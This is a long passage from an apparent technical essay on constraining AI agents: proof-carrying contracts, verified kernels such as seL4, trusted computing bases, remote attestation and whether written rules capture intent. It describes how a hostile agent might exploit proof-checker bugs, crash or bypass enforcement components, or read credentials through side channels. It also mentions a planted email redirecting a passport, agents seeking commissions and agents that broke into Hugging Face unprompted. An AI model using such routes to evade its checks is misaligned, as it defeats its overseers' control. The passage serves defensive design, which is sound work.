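The agent cannot meet the proof obligation by arguing that the hotel will probably charge less than 1,150 euros, because the proof must cover every total that the model allows. It could instead request a lower cap of 1,100 euros or less.

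A contract can also make a working tool useless by hiding too much from the agent. If the contract hid the running total, the agent would have to prove the booking safe for every total up to 2,000 euros, and no booking with a cap above zero would pass.

### The check before execution

Writing and checking a proof takes time, during which the state may change. The Airlock deals with this as follows:

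1. It reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, writes a proof based on that view, and specifies a number n of control steps that may pass before the call runs.
3. The Airlock confirms that the contract includes the tool, that the input has the right form, and that no other call has run since the view.
4. It constructs the obligation itself from the contract, the tool models and the view. An agent that could choose the statement might prove something true but irrelevant.
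5. The proof checker examines the proof while the Airlock continues to run control steps.
6. If the checker accepts the proof and at most n control steps have passed, the Airlock runs the call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

To allow for the delay, the agent has to prove that the call will still be admissible after up to n control steps. Let Dₙ(s, u) hold if the control step's model allows state u to follow state s within n steps. The full obligation is then:

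Oblₙ(i, v) = ∀s ∀u (View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ Dₙ(s, u) ⇒ Adm(i, u))

In the paper's illustration, the agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, that gives an address for the passport. When the agent tries to send the passport there, the Airlock blocks the action because the address isn't the consulate's, without having to detect that the email is an attack. It also blocks the agent from booking a partner hotel that has no rating, without having to detect that the agent is seeking the commission.

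The same check controls payment. Before the work starts, the family places 300 euros with the Airlock, separate from the travel budget. To collect the money, the agent calls the settlement tool, whose model covers only states in which all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted, so the agent has to prove that it has finished the job. A claim made while the visa is pending fails, but once the agent has a valid proof, the family can't withhold the payment.

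### Why the clauses always hold

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | Every statement that the checker accepts as proved is true | A bug lets through a false claim about the budget |
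| A2, coverage | The tool models include every state that can arise during a call they cover | A hotel adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| A3, initialisation and control | The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and never breaks them afterwards | The control step waits until it is too late to close by the deadline |
| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Someone changes a cap from 260 to 620 euros after the check |

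The proof is by induction on the operations that the Airlock runs, each either a control step or one of the agent's calls. A2 and A3 imply that the contract's initial state satisfies the clauses. Now suppose the clauses hold when some later operation begins.

If the operation is a control step, A3 guarantees that every state in the step's model satisfies the clauses. A2 guarantees that the model includes every state that really occurs, so the clauses hold throughout the step.

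If the step is a call by the agent, the checker has accepted a proof of the obligation, so the obligation is true by A1. By A4, the view came from an earlier state in the same run, and at most n control steps have happened since. The clauses held in that earlier state, so the obligation applies to the state where the call starts. Every state in the tool's model therefore satisfies the clauses, and by A2 so does every state that really occurs.

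In both cases, the clauses still hold when the operation ends, so they also hold when the next one begins. If an operation never ends, they hold for as long as it continues.

The argument doesn't depend on the agent's motives or on how it found its proofs. But the agent must be able to act only through the Airlock, the requirement Anderson called "always invoked". If the agent could also pay hotels directly, A2 would require every model to include those payments. The agent could then overspend during any call, so it could never prove a call safe.

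The control step has to be able to act before trouble arrives, which the paper illustrates with an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget B. Let b be the bill so far, r the rate at which it grows, and h the time needed to shut the jobs down. The clause is

b + r × h ≤ B

so there is always enough money left to stop. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost 10 euros a minute, and shutting down takes five minutes. If the control step waits one minute at a time, it can do so as long as the bill plus six minutes of charges stays within 1,000 euros. At a bill of 940 euros it can wait once more. At 950 it has to stop the jobs, which may cost another 50 euros and uses up exactly what is left.

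The theorem concerns a safety property in Schneider's sense, so it doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip. It also applies to the recorded state, and it protects the family's actual money only if the records stay accurate and the clauses express what the family wanted.

### Why the model must include hidden fees

Suppose a hotel advertises a room for 1,090 euros and adds a booking fee of 20 euros. If the tool's model included only the advertised price, the agent could prove that the total would rise from 900 to 1,990 euros, when it would actually rise to 2,010. The proof would be valid and the Airlock would have followed its procedure, but the family would be over budget because A2 was false.

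If the model allows for a fee of up to 20 euros, the possible totals include 2,010 euros, and the agent can no longer prove the call safe. It can then book a room for at most 1,080 euros. The agent doesn't have to know whether the hotel will charge the fee.

The paper's payment tool avoids the need to predict individual fees by using payment methods with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The Airlock first records the full cap in a ledger and only then asks the payment provider to issue a card with that limit. This works if only the Airlock can request cards and the provider never lets charges exceed the limit. The ledger then always shows at least as much as the hotels have charged:

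charged ≤ limits issued ≤ amounts in the ledger ≤ 2,000 euros

The Airlock records the cap in the ledger before it gets a receipt. If it waited for the receipt, the ledger would still show a total of 900 euros after a booking of 1,000, and the agent could book another room for 1,000 euros, taking the real total to 2,900. Recording the cap first also covers charges that arrive after the contract has closed, as long as nobody can issue new cards.

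The Airlock keeps each entry in the ledger when a booking times out, because the hotel might still charge the card. A failed booking with a cap of 600 euros would therefore leave the agent with 600 euros less to spend, even if the hotel never charged it. A more elaborate tool might release the money after confirming that the provider had cancelled the card, but its designers would need to prove that this was safe.

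### What a policy engine would refuse

To keep three nights within 2,000 euros, someone writing a policy might limit each night to 600 euros. This is safe, but it blocks a plan with one night at 900 euros and two at 500, which costs only 1,900. Under the proof-carrying contract, the agent can book all three rooms, because only the total has to stay within the budget.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Given the tool models and the agent's view, any policy that allows only safe calls will allow only calls whose obligation is true. Policy writers also have to work out in advance every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm, whereas contract writers only describe what must stay true and what the tools can do.

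For a simple budget, the difference is small. The office agent's running total already enforces exactly what the obligation requires, and if the policy engine could keep a total, a policy author would not need to fall back on a per-night limit. Proofs become useful when the exact rule is hard to derive, or when no algorithm can decide it in every case.

Even then, the Airlock will refuse some safe calls, because it accepts only calls that the agent can prove are safe. Pérez-Acle's result about approval rules also applies to proofs, so if a tool runs arbitrary scripts, some safe scripts will have no proof that they are safe.

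A firm can combine the two methods. If someone has proved a policy safe, the agent can reuse that proof for each call by confirming that the policy permits the call and attaching the proof. It needs a new proof only for actions the policy would refuse.

### When no proof arrives in time

A safe action is blocked if the agent can't find a proof before its control steps run out. The failure may not show whether the action was unsafe, the tool model was too cautious, or the agent needed more time. The agent can ask for a longer delay, but its proof then has to cover more possible changes.

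In the cloud example, suppose the bill is 900 euros and the agent wants to add a job that costs 5 euros a minute. The total rate would rise to 15 euros a minute, so shutting down could cost 75 euros. If the job started immediately, the clause would hold, since 900 + 75 = 975. After two more minutes of existing charges, the sum could be 995 euros, and after three it could be 1,005. With control steps one minute apart, the agent can therefore prove the launch safe with a delay of two steps but not three. If finding and checking the proof takes longer than two steps, the agent has to wait for a new view, and by then the bill may be too high.

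Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that common contract templates could reduce many requests to familiar arithmetic or a few cases, which Lean's existing tools can prove automatically. Other requests may still need substantial reasoning, and the agent can pass those to a specialist prover. They also propose reusable modules, each containing tools, models of those tools and proofs about them. For example, a payment module could include a proof that a card never costs more than its cap, and agents could use the module under many contracts.

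Combining modules requires a further check that they don't interfere with each other. For example, while the booking tool runs, a hotel may charge a card that the payment tool issued earlier. The payment module's proofs still apply only if its model allows for charges made while the module is idle.

The paper's definitions and theorems have been formalised in Lean 4, and the code and proofs are public. The formalisation shows that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a particular bank respects its spending limits or that a booking service behaves as its model describes.

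Nobody has yet evaluated the design in use. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs, and the paper reports no benchmark results. Ciliberto and colleagues list what an evaluation would need to measure: whether contracts capture the intended task, how often agents find proofs in time, and how the whole system's overhead compares with that of other safeguards. An evaluation would also have to count completed tasks, since otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. Figures exist for how much ordinary work *Kairos* and *Tether* block, but not yet for proof-carrying contracts. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract, and leaves agents that share resources or hire subcontractors to later work.

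## Verifying the component and protecting it from the agent

The guarantees of *Tether* and of proof-carrying contracts hold only if the trusted computing base works as designed. This base includes the policy engine or proof checker, as well as the operating system and processor it runs on. An agent that is good at finding flaws can look for them in any of these parts.

### What a proof about a program establishes

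Suppose a programmer writes the office firm's budget check in C and stores amounts in cents as 32-bit numbers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. The month's total is 9,000 euros, and the agent asks to pay 21.47 million euros. The sum is too large for the variable, and on most machines it wraps round to a negative number. A negative total is below the limit, so the component allows a payment that the firm's rule correctly forbids.

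A machine-checked proof of functional correctness rules out errors like this. It compares the program with an abstract specification, which describes what the program should do but not how. Here the specification might be that the component allows a payment exactly when the amount is positive and the new total is at most 10,000 euros. The proof shows that the program can do only what the specification permits, a relationship called refinement. If B(X) is the set of possible behaviours of X, then

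B(program) ⊆ B(specification)

Any safety property that holds for every behaviour of the specification also holds for the program, so engineers can prove the property about the specification, which is shorter and simpler. This shortcut doesn't work for secrecy rules such as noninterference, which need a separate proof.

A proof about C code uses a mathematical description of what each C statement does. The proof holds for the running machine only if the compiler translates the code faithfully, nothing else on the machine overwrites the program's memory, and the processor behaves as its manual describes.

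### What it took to verify seL4

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first proof of this kind for a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, so it handles only basic jobs such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, while device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. It still has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof takes up 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C.

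Designing and programming the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Most of the work was finding and proving more than 150 invariants, such as "every reference points to an object of the right type". Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need about six person-years of proof.

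Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof then exposed 144 more. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some of these could crash the kernel or open a security hole. If the proof's assumptions hold, the finished kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request from a program can subvert it.

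Changing a verified program can take a lot of work. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove correct. But a new kind of single-use permission, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. Companies that revise their agent software every few weeks could not work at that pace.

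seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what engineers still have to take on trust:

- The kernel's assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this is about 340 lines.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel and leave it in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards can, do not overwrite the kernel.
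- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which secrets could leak. The project says that this is untrue, because the model leaves out timing. Only the secrecy proof depends on this assumption.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors this assumption is no longer necessary, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled program matches the C code.

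Installing seL4 doesn't make the rest of a system trustworthy. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns users to check which proofs cover their configuration and to verify the critical programs that run on top of seL4. For example, the office firm's server probably has several processor cores, but Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof for a multi-core version as work in progress.

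### Trusting the proof checker

Nobody can check 200,000 lines of proof by eye, so a reader has to trust the program that checked them. That program can be very small, like the 300-line Python checker for Metamath. seL4's proofs use a larger system, Isabelle/HOL, in which only a small core can declare a statement proved. A mistake elsewhere in Isabelle may stop it from finding a proof but cannot make it accept an invalid one. Isabelle can also export a proof for a separate small checker to examine. Lean, which *Tether* uses, has a similar small core.

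Even a 300-line checker depends on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor. If the proof is finished before the component goes into use, the firm can reduce this dependence by running independently written checkers on different machines. To be accepted, a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in every one of these setups.

The seL4 project considers a mistake in the prover very unlikely and advises anyone who is worried to look at the proof's assumptions instead. That is good advice when people write proofs in good faith. A proof-carrying contract needs a more reliable checker, because the agent writes the proofs and would gain if the checker accepted a false one. A hostile agent that found a bug in the checker would exploit it instead of reporting it as a mathematician would. The sandbox that enforces the contract could require two different checkers to accept each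 proof, which would add little delay because checking is fast.

### How much of a current design is verified

*Tether* is one of the most thoroughly verified designs for AI agents. Its threat model lists the following as trusted:

| Trusted part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel of the host computer | Runs everything else and keeps programs apart |
| System-call tracer | Records what each command does |
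| File-system overlay | Holds a command's changes until the engine has decided |
| Network proxy | Holds outgoing requests until the engine has decided |
| Action inference | Translates system calls into the eleven abstract actions |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | Run the policy engine |
| Lean's proof-checking core | Checked the proofs about the engine and the policy |

The proofs cover the policy engine and its 24 rules but none of the parts in the table, even though the engine and rules depend on all of them. The host runs Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one computer uses only a fraction of them. The table leaves out the processor, which NIST's definition of a trusted computing base would include. The threat model excludes attacks on the kernel and escapes from the sandbox.

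The flaws found in testing were in these unproved parts, and the researchers could judge whether their repairs were complete only by testing further. Making the engine faster could also leave more of the running code unproved, because the proofs cover the Lean version. For heavier use, the researchers suggest writing a second version in a faster language such as Rust and comparing the two versions' answers on many inputs.

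A firm could shrink the trusted part by running the enforcement component directly on seL4 and confining the agent's Linux to a virtual machine. A flaw in that Linux would then not give the agent control of the component. This arrangement would suit a design like *Kairos*, which checks only what leaves the virtual machine. It would help *Tether* less, because *Tether* depends on a record of what happens inside the agent's Linux, and a compromised Linux could falsify that record.

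### Where bugs in verified systems lay

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several computers, and all three came with machine-checked proofs. The search found 16 bugs:

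| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server accepted the same update twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make the tool pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

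The last row is strong evidence that verification works, since mature systems without proofs often have bugs in their protocols. The other rows show how a correct proof can rest on a false assumption. The server that accepted duplicate updates followed an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them.

The office firm's component could fail in the same way. Suppose the verified core approves a payment of 400 euros that brings the month's total to 10,000. The code that connects to the bank gets no reply and sends the payment again. If the bank pays twice, the firm has spent 10,400 euros, even though the core counted correctly.

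Most of the bugs in the connecting code could crash a server. A crash in an enforcement component is harmless only if the agent can't act while the component is down. If requests go through unchecked while the component restarts, an agent that can crash it can also bypass it.

Fonseca and colleagues point out that the faulty parts were usually only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can test them intensively. The tests they built automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They found the bugs in these parts and none in the rest of the trusted computing base, such as the operating system. This is partly because the study excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, all of which an attacker could still target.

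Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes a similar gap in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft's published formal specification covers the core protocol but not details such as replacing a failed machine or handling corrupted messages. Antithesis sells software testing, so it benefits from this conclusion, but its point about the specification holds regardless.

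### Checking which program is running

A proof is useless if the machine is running a different program. The firm can inspect a computer in its own office, but most agents run in data centres that belong to someone else. Remote attestation lets an outsider check the software on a distant machine. It relies on a processor with a secret signing key and a certificate from the manufacturer:

1. When the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
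2. The firm sends a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
4. The firm checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against that of the program it expects.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report after swapping the program. Processors that offer attestation can usually also encrypt a virtual machine's memory so the data centre's software cannot read it.

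*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built on hardware of this kind from AMD and Nvidia. Omega is designed for the case where an attacker controls the data centre's software, including the host's operating system. Inside one protected virtual machine, the processor enforces three levels of privilege. A small monitor has the highest level, the software that applies the policy has the middle one, and the agents have the lowest. An agent therefore can't read or change the memory of the program that checks it. Attestation also covers the language model and the agent's other parts, so the firm can tell if someone has replaced the model.

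Without such hardware, whoever administers the computer can defeat the component. *Right to History* keeps a log of an agent's actions, protected by hashes that reveal any later change. But the paper acknowledges in its threat model that someone with full administrator rights could stop the component, rewrite the log and recompute the hashes to match. It leaves trusted hardware, and keeping copies of the hashes elsewhere, to future work. The office firm should at least make sure its agent never has administrator rights on the machine where the component runs.

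A valid attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is correct. If the budget check in C had the overflow bug, its hash would still match. The report also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as expected once it has passed attestation, and don't try to detect a later takeover.

They also exclude physical and side-channel attacks. Someone with access to the machine might be able to read or alter what passes between its chips. An attacker who extracted the signing key could produce valid reports for any program, including one running on an unprotected computer. A side channel is an unintended signal that reveals secret data, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. An agent can't physically tamper with the hardware itself, but software sharing a processor with the component may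 be able to measure timing.

Although seL4's proofs of correctness don't depend on the assumption about leaks, a side channel can still break the budget rule, because the enforcement component holds passwords. If the office agent learned the bank password this way, it could pay suppliers through any other connection it had and exceed the budget, even if the code that checks the budget had no faults. The firm can reduce this risk by putting the component on a separate machine and asking the bank to accept payments only from that machine.

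Some papers use "attestation" to mean something else. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for signed reports about an agent's behaviour, which a central program compares with the agent's permitted files, sites and tools. The system detected all four kinds of attack the researchers implemented, typically within a second. But it responds to violations after they happen, so an agent could send a forbidden email before the system reacts.

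### What AI attackers can do

Engineers have usually trusted large unverified programs because years of attacks had exposed most of the easy flaws, and finding new ones took scarce experts a long time. AI has weakened this reason for trust. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

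The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's security design had been reviewed and contained no deliberate way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The attack was easier in this test because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The models also had a whole network to explore, whereas an enforcement component offers an agent far fewer ways in and can refuse requests along the way. The result is therefore better evidence about the rest of the trusted computing base, which is more like a company network than a 300-line checker. It doesn't show that a model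 could break a small verified component.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that agents could get past a real boundary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face.

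OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company now contains its models in research, in use by its own staff and after release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives some details. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research jobs, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

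Stopping a model within 35 seconds is useful against an attack that takes five hours, if someone or something notices the attack in time. It is too slow to prevent single actions, since an office agent could send the payroll file to many addresses in those 35 seconds. A halt system limits how long a failure lasts, but the firm still needs a component that checks each action in advance.

### Whether AI also makes verification cheaper

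The same progress could help the defenders. Most of the effort in building seL4 went into the proof, and a language model can now do much of that kind of work. If writing proofs took as little effort as writing code, engineers could verify far more of the trusted computing base than the few thousand lines that were practical in 2009.

*Tether* provides some evidence for this. A language model wrote its proofs, and the researchers checked each new version of the policy against the invariants. Repeated proof was part of ordinary development, whereas one awkward change to seL4 took a person-year. But a policy of 24 rules over eleven abstract actions is much simpler than a kernel, so the example doesn't show how much work an AI-written proof of a whole operating system would take.

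Proofs that take little work to write would also help with the code that connects a verified program to the network and disk, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in their study. Someone would first have to describe exactly how the network, the disk and the bank's service behave, including when they fail. A model can draft that description, but a proof checker can't establish that it is true. Engineers have to test it against the real systems, and AI can help by generating and running the tests. As the seL4 project acknowledges, no proof about software rules out a faulty or altered chip.

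Defenders can also use AI to attack their own components. Anderson's tiger teams were made up of scarce experts, but a firm can now run a capable model against its component every night. A failed attack still does not prove that the component is secure, as Anderson's panel observed, but hundreds of failures by a strong attacker are better evidence than a few by a weak one. OpenAI expects AI to give defenders only a brief advantage, which they will lose if they are slow to fix what they find.

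Whether attackers or defenders gain more from easier searching for flaws depends on the size of the trusted computing base. An attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them, so the attacker benefits more when the code runs to millions of lines. Proving a small component correct removes whole classes of flaw permanently, however skilled the attacker becomes. The office firm would therefore gain more from moving its budget check and bank password to a small separate machine than from proving more theorems about an engine that shares a large operating system with the agent.

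## Whether the written rule protects what people meant

Suppose the office firm has put its budget check on a small separate machine and proved the program correct. The machine will enforce the rule as written, but the firm can still overspend if the bank takes money that the machine never records or if the rule leaves something out.

### Compliance, fidelity and adequacy

Ciliberto and colleagues separate three claims that are easy to confuse. Compliance means the component's records always satisfy the rule, and their theorem on proof-carrying contracts establishes this. Fidelity means the records describe the world correctly. Adequacy means that whenever the records are correct and satisfy the rule, the world is safe in the sense people wanted.

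Let w be the world and s the records. C(s) means that the records satisfy the rule, ρ(w, s) that they describe the world correctly, and Safe(w) that the world has the protection people want. E(w, s, w′, s′) holds if the world and the records can change from w and s to w′ and s′ while a permitted operation runs. The last two claims are then:

Fidelity: ρ(w, s) ∧ E(w, s, w′, s′) ⇒ ρ(w′, s′)

Adequacy: ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

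E includes everything else that happens during the operation, such as a late charge from an earlier purchase. If the records are correct when the contract starts, fidelity keeps them correct through each operation. Compliance ensures that the records satisfy the rule throughout, so by adequacy the world is safe until the contract closes.

The proof checker verifies only compliance. The firm has to establish fidelity and adequacy itself before the agent starts work, and some of the evidence for them is about banks and hotels.

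### A fee that nobody records

For the office budget, let a(w) be the money that has really left the account this month and b(s) the total in the records. The records are correct if a(w) ≤ b(s). Adequacy then follows from a(w) ≤ b(s) ≤ 10,000.

Fidelity is harder. Suppose the records show 9,590 euros spent, and the agent pays a foreign supplier another 400. The bank bills a 15-euro fee separately. The records now show 9,990 euros spent, but 10,005 have left the account. The component worked correctly, and checking its records later wouldn't reveal the problem, because they don't include the fee.

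As with the hotel's booking fee, the firm can allow for the highest possible fee or use an account whose spending limit includes fees. Both solutions depend on the bank keeping a promise, and no proof about the component can guarantee that it will.

Fidelity also depends on what a record is supposed to mean. A hotel's confirmation could mean "the hotel confirmed this room on Monday", which stays true if the hotel later cancels, or "the hotel is holding this room", which becomes false. For the second meaning, Ciliberto and colleagues require two conditions: the component records only genuine confirmations, and the hotel keeps each room until the confirmation expires. A digital signature helps with the first condition by showing who sent the message, but not with the second, because a hotel can sign a confirmation and still give the room away.

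### A trip that satisfies every clause

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate a failure of adequacy with a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a flight to Lisbon for 10 May and a hotel there from 3 to 6 May, all within budget. The records would be accurate and satisfy every clause, but the trip would be useless because the hotel stay ends before the flight. If the contract releases the agency's fee once both bookings exist, the agent can prove it has finished the job and collect the fee.

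The family can add a clause requiring the hotel dates to fit the flight, but the flight might still land after the hotel's reception closes, or the return flight might leave from another city. An agent working for the family might notice such problems and avoid them, but one that earns commission on certain bookings has a reason to look for whatever the clauses still allow.

A proof of adequacy doesn't guarantee that the rule protects what people meant, because someone also has to write the formula for Safe. If that formula leaves out the dates too, the proof will succeed and the family still won't have a usable trip. At some point a person has to read a formula and decide whether it matches what they meant.

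However, an incomplete rule isn't always dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a system that maximises a written score, and treats the score as seriously defective only if some behaviour with the highest possible score is unacceptable. An enforcement component needs a stricter test. Because the agent may choose anything the rule permits, every permitted behaviour it can carry out must be acceptable. The office budget doesn't specify who may receive money. This omission is harmless if the agent's only payment tool pays approved suppliers against purchase orders, but serious if the agent can pay anyone.

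Since no contract covers everything, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest listing each assumption and deciding how to handle it. The parties might prove it, make someone responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. In their illustration, the parties prove that the clauses imply Safe but still accept the risk that Safe leaves something out.

### Why narrow rules are easier to write

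| Rule | What the component must know | What keeps that information accurate | Harm the rule still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 10,000 euros a month | The amount of each payment, with fees | Only the component can pay, and the bank respects its limits | Buying worthless goods from an approved supplier |
| Never open the payroll file | Which file each program opens | The kernel handles every file access | Reading a copy of the salaries that nobody listed |
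| Contact only listed addresses | Where each message is going | The agent has no other network connection | Sending a listed customer false information |
| Cause no harm | Every effect on everyone | Nothing | Anything the component fails to foresee |

The first three rules concern things that the component observes and controls. Two people looking at the same payment will agree whether it breaks the limit, and they can tell before the money is sent. But harm may come weeks later, through other people's decisions, and people often disagree about what counts as harm.

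"Cause no harm" is very hard to specify, even when the only concern is harm to other computers. A commenter in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and crashes it by triggering an unknown bug. Engineers could prove that the program does exactly what its designers intended, but to prove that it never breaks anyone else's system, they would need a model of every system it might contact, including its bugs.

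Permitted actions can therefore still cause harm under narrow rules. *Tether* excludes more than a fifth of the attacks in each of its benchmarks from its scope because detecting them required judging content. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract can benefit both its parties and hurt someone else, for instance by making a threat more credible.

Blocking individual actions may not make the whole task safe either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. In one, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions in simulated transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and the review rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very uncertain.

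*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tries to cover more by checking an agent's behaviour against the purpose of its deployment. That purpose comes from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's intentions, in that order of priority. It doesn't include the user's request, so a user can't widen the office agent's job by asking for something else. The check could catch a payment that is within budget but unrelated to the firm's business. But deciding whether a payment fits a purpose usually takes judgement, so the firm would lose some of the certainty of a fixed rule.

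### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that Tegmark and Omohundro, and Dalrymple and colleagues, hoped for far more than proofs can do. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, which gave them assurance about bugs in the code but not about a short circuit or the physical landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

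Dickson thinks the models needed for the most serious threats don't exist. Proving that a new virus is harmless would mean simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, whereas a human body has around 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about its starting state, and a multi-year Google project had mapped about a millionth of a human brain. Misinformation may be harder still, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker agrees about biology and welcomes verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

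Omohundro replied that the main aim was to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, and that this didn't require predicting everything. For example, a DNA synthesis machine can refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a body that has judged it safe, so the machine doesn't have to work out whether the sequence is dangerous. The proof then only has to show that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. Another commenter made a similar point about Dalrymple and colleagues, whose examples include machines that cannot make certain known pathogens.

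Omohundro also pointed out that proofs don't always require simulation. A weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v, has the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

This total never changes, so we know without calculating the weight's path that it can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Similarly, the component can limit total spending from the office budget without predicting what the agent will buy. Both arguments fail if something outside the model interferes, such as a hand pushing the weight or a bank charging an unrecorded fee.

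Omohundro argued that engineers have built millions of reliable bridges by following design rules, so an AI could be required to prove that its design follows them. A commenter objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that current practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and proposed proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries. Those proofs would need much better models than the design rules provide.

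Omohundro went too far in claiming that any safe system has a proof of its safety. The argument relied on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only for statements that follow from the chosen axioms. A program can be safe even though the axioms are too weak to prove it, as with the safe scripts that Pérez-Acle's approval rules must reject. Omohundro's more practical advice, to design systems that engineers can verify, doesn't depend on this claim.

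Dickson has the better case on harm to bodies, minds and societies, because nobody has a model of these that could support the proof. Progress in AI since 2024 has done little to change that, because it has mainly made proofs easier to find, which Dickson expected. Omohundro has the better case on stolen keys, unauthorised payments and unsigned DNA orders, where engineers can design the boundary and define a violation exactly. Someone still has to check that the real machine matches the design. Requiring a signature on DNA orders also leaves a committee to judge whether each sequence is dangerous, so the proof gives no protection if the committee signs a dangerous one.

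### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The strongest claim that a broad rule could be written after all comes from *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by davidad (David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*). Like the proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, his plan relies on a world model and a verifier, and it needs people to agree on limits the AI must stay within.

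The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that suitable limits exist. ("Deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions.) It supposes a set of features f₁, …, fₙ, each of which gives a possible course of events h a score whose best value is 0. People must be able to understand the features, and two things must be true:

- If every fᵢ(h) is close to 0, humanity very probably avoids an existential catastrophe.
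- Technology within reach of current science can very probably keep every score at 0.

This claim is about adequacy, and Safe here means survival, so nobody has to formalise everything people value. A disappointing world could still score perfectly, as long as the worst outcomes are very unlikely. The second condition excludes limits that are safe but impossible to meet.

davidad's optimism came largely from work by Critch and Garrabrant on formalising boundaries, such as the membrane that separates a cell from its surroundings. A rule built on this idea might forbid an AI to interfere with anything inside a person's skin without consent. That is far simpler than a theory of human welfare, and it would rule out many ways of killing people.

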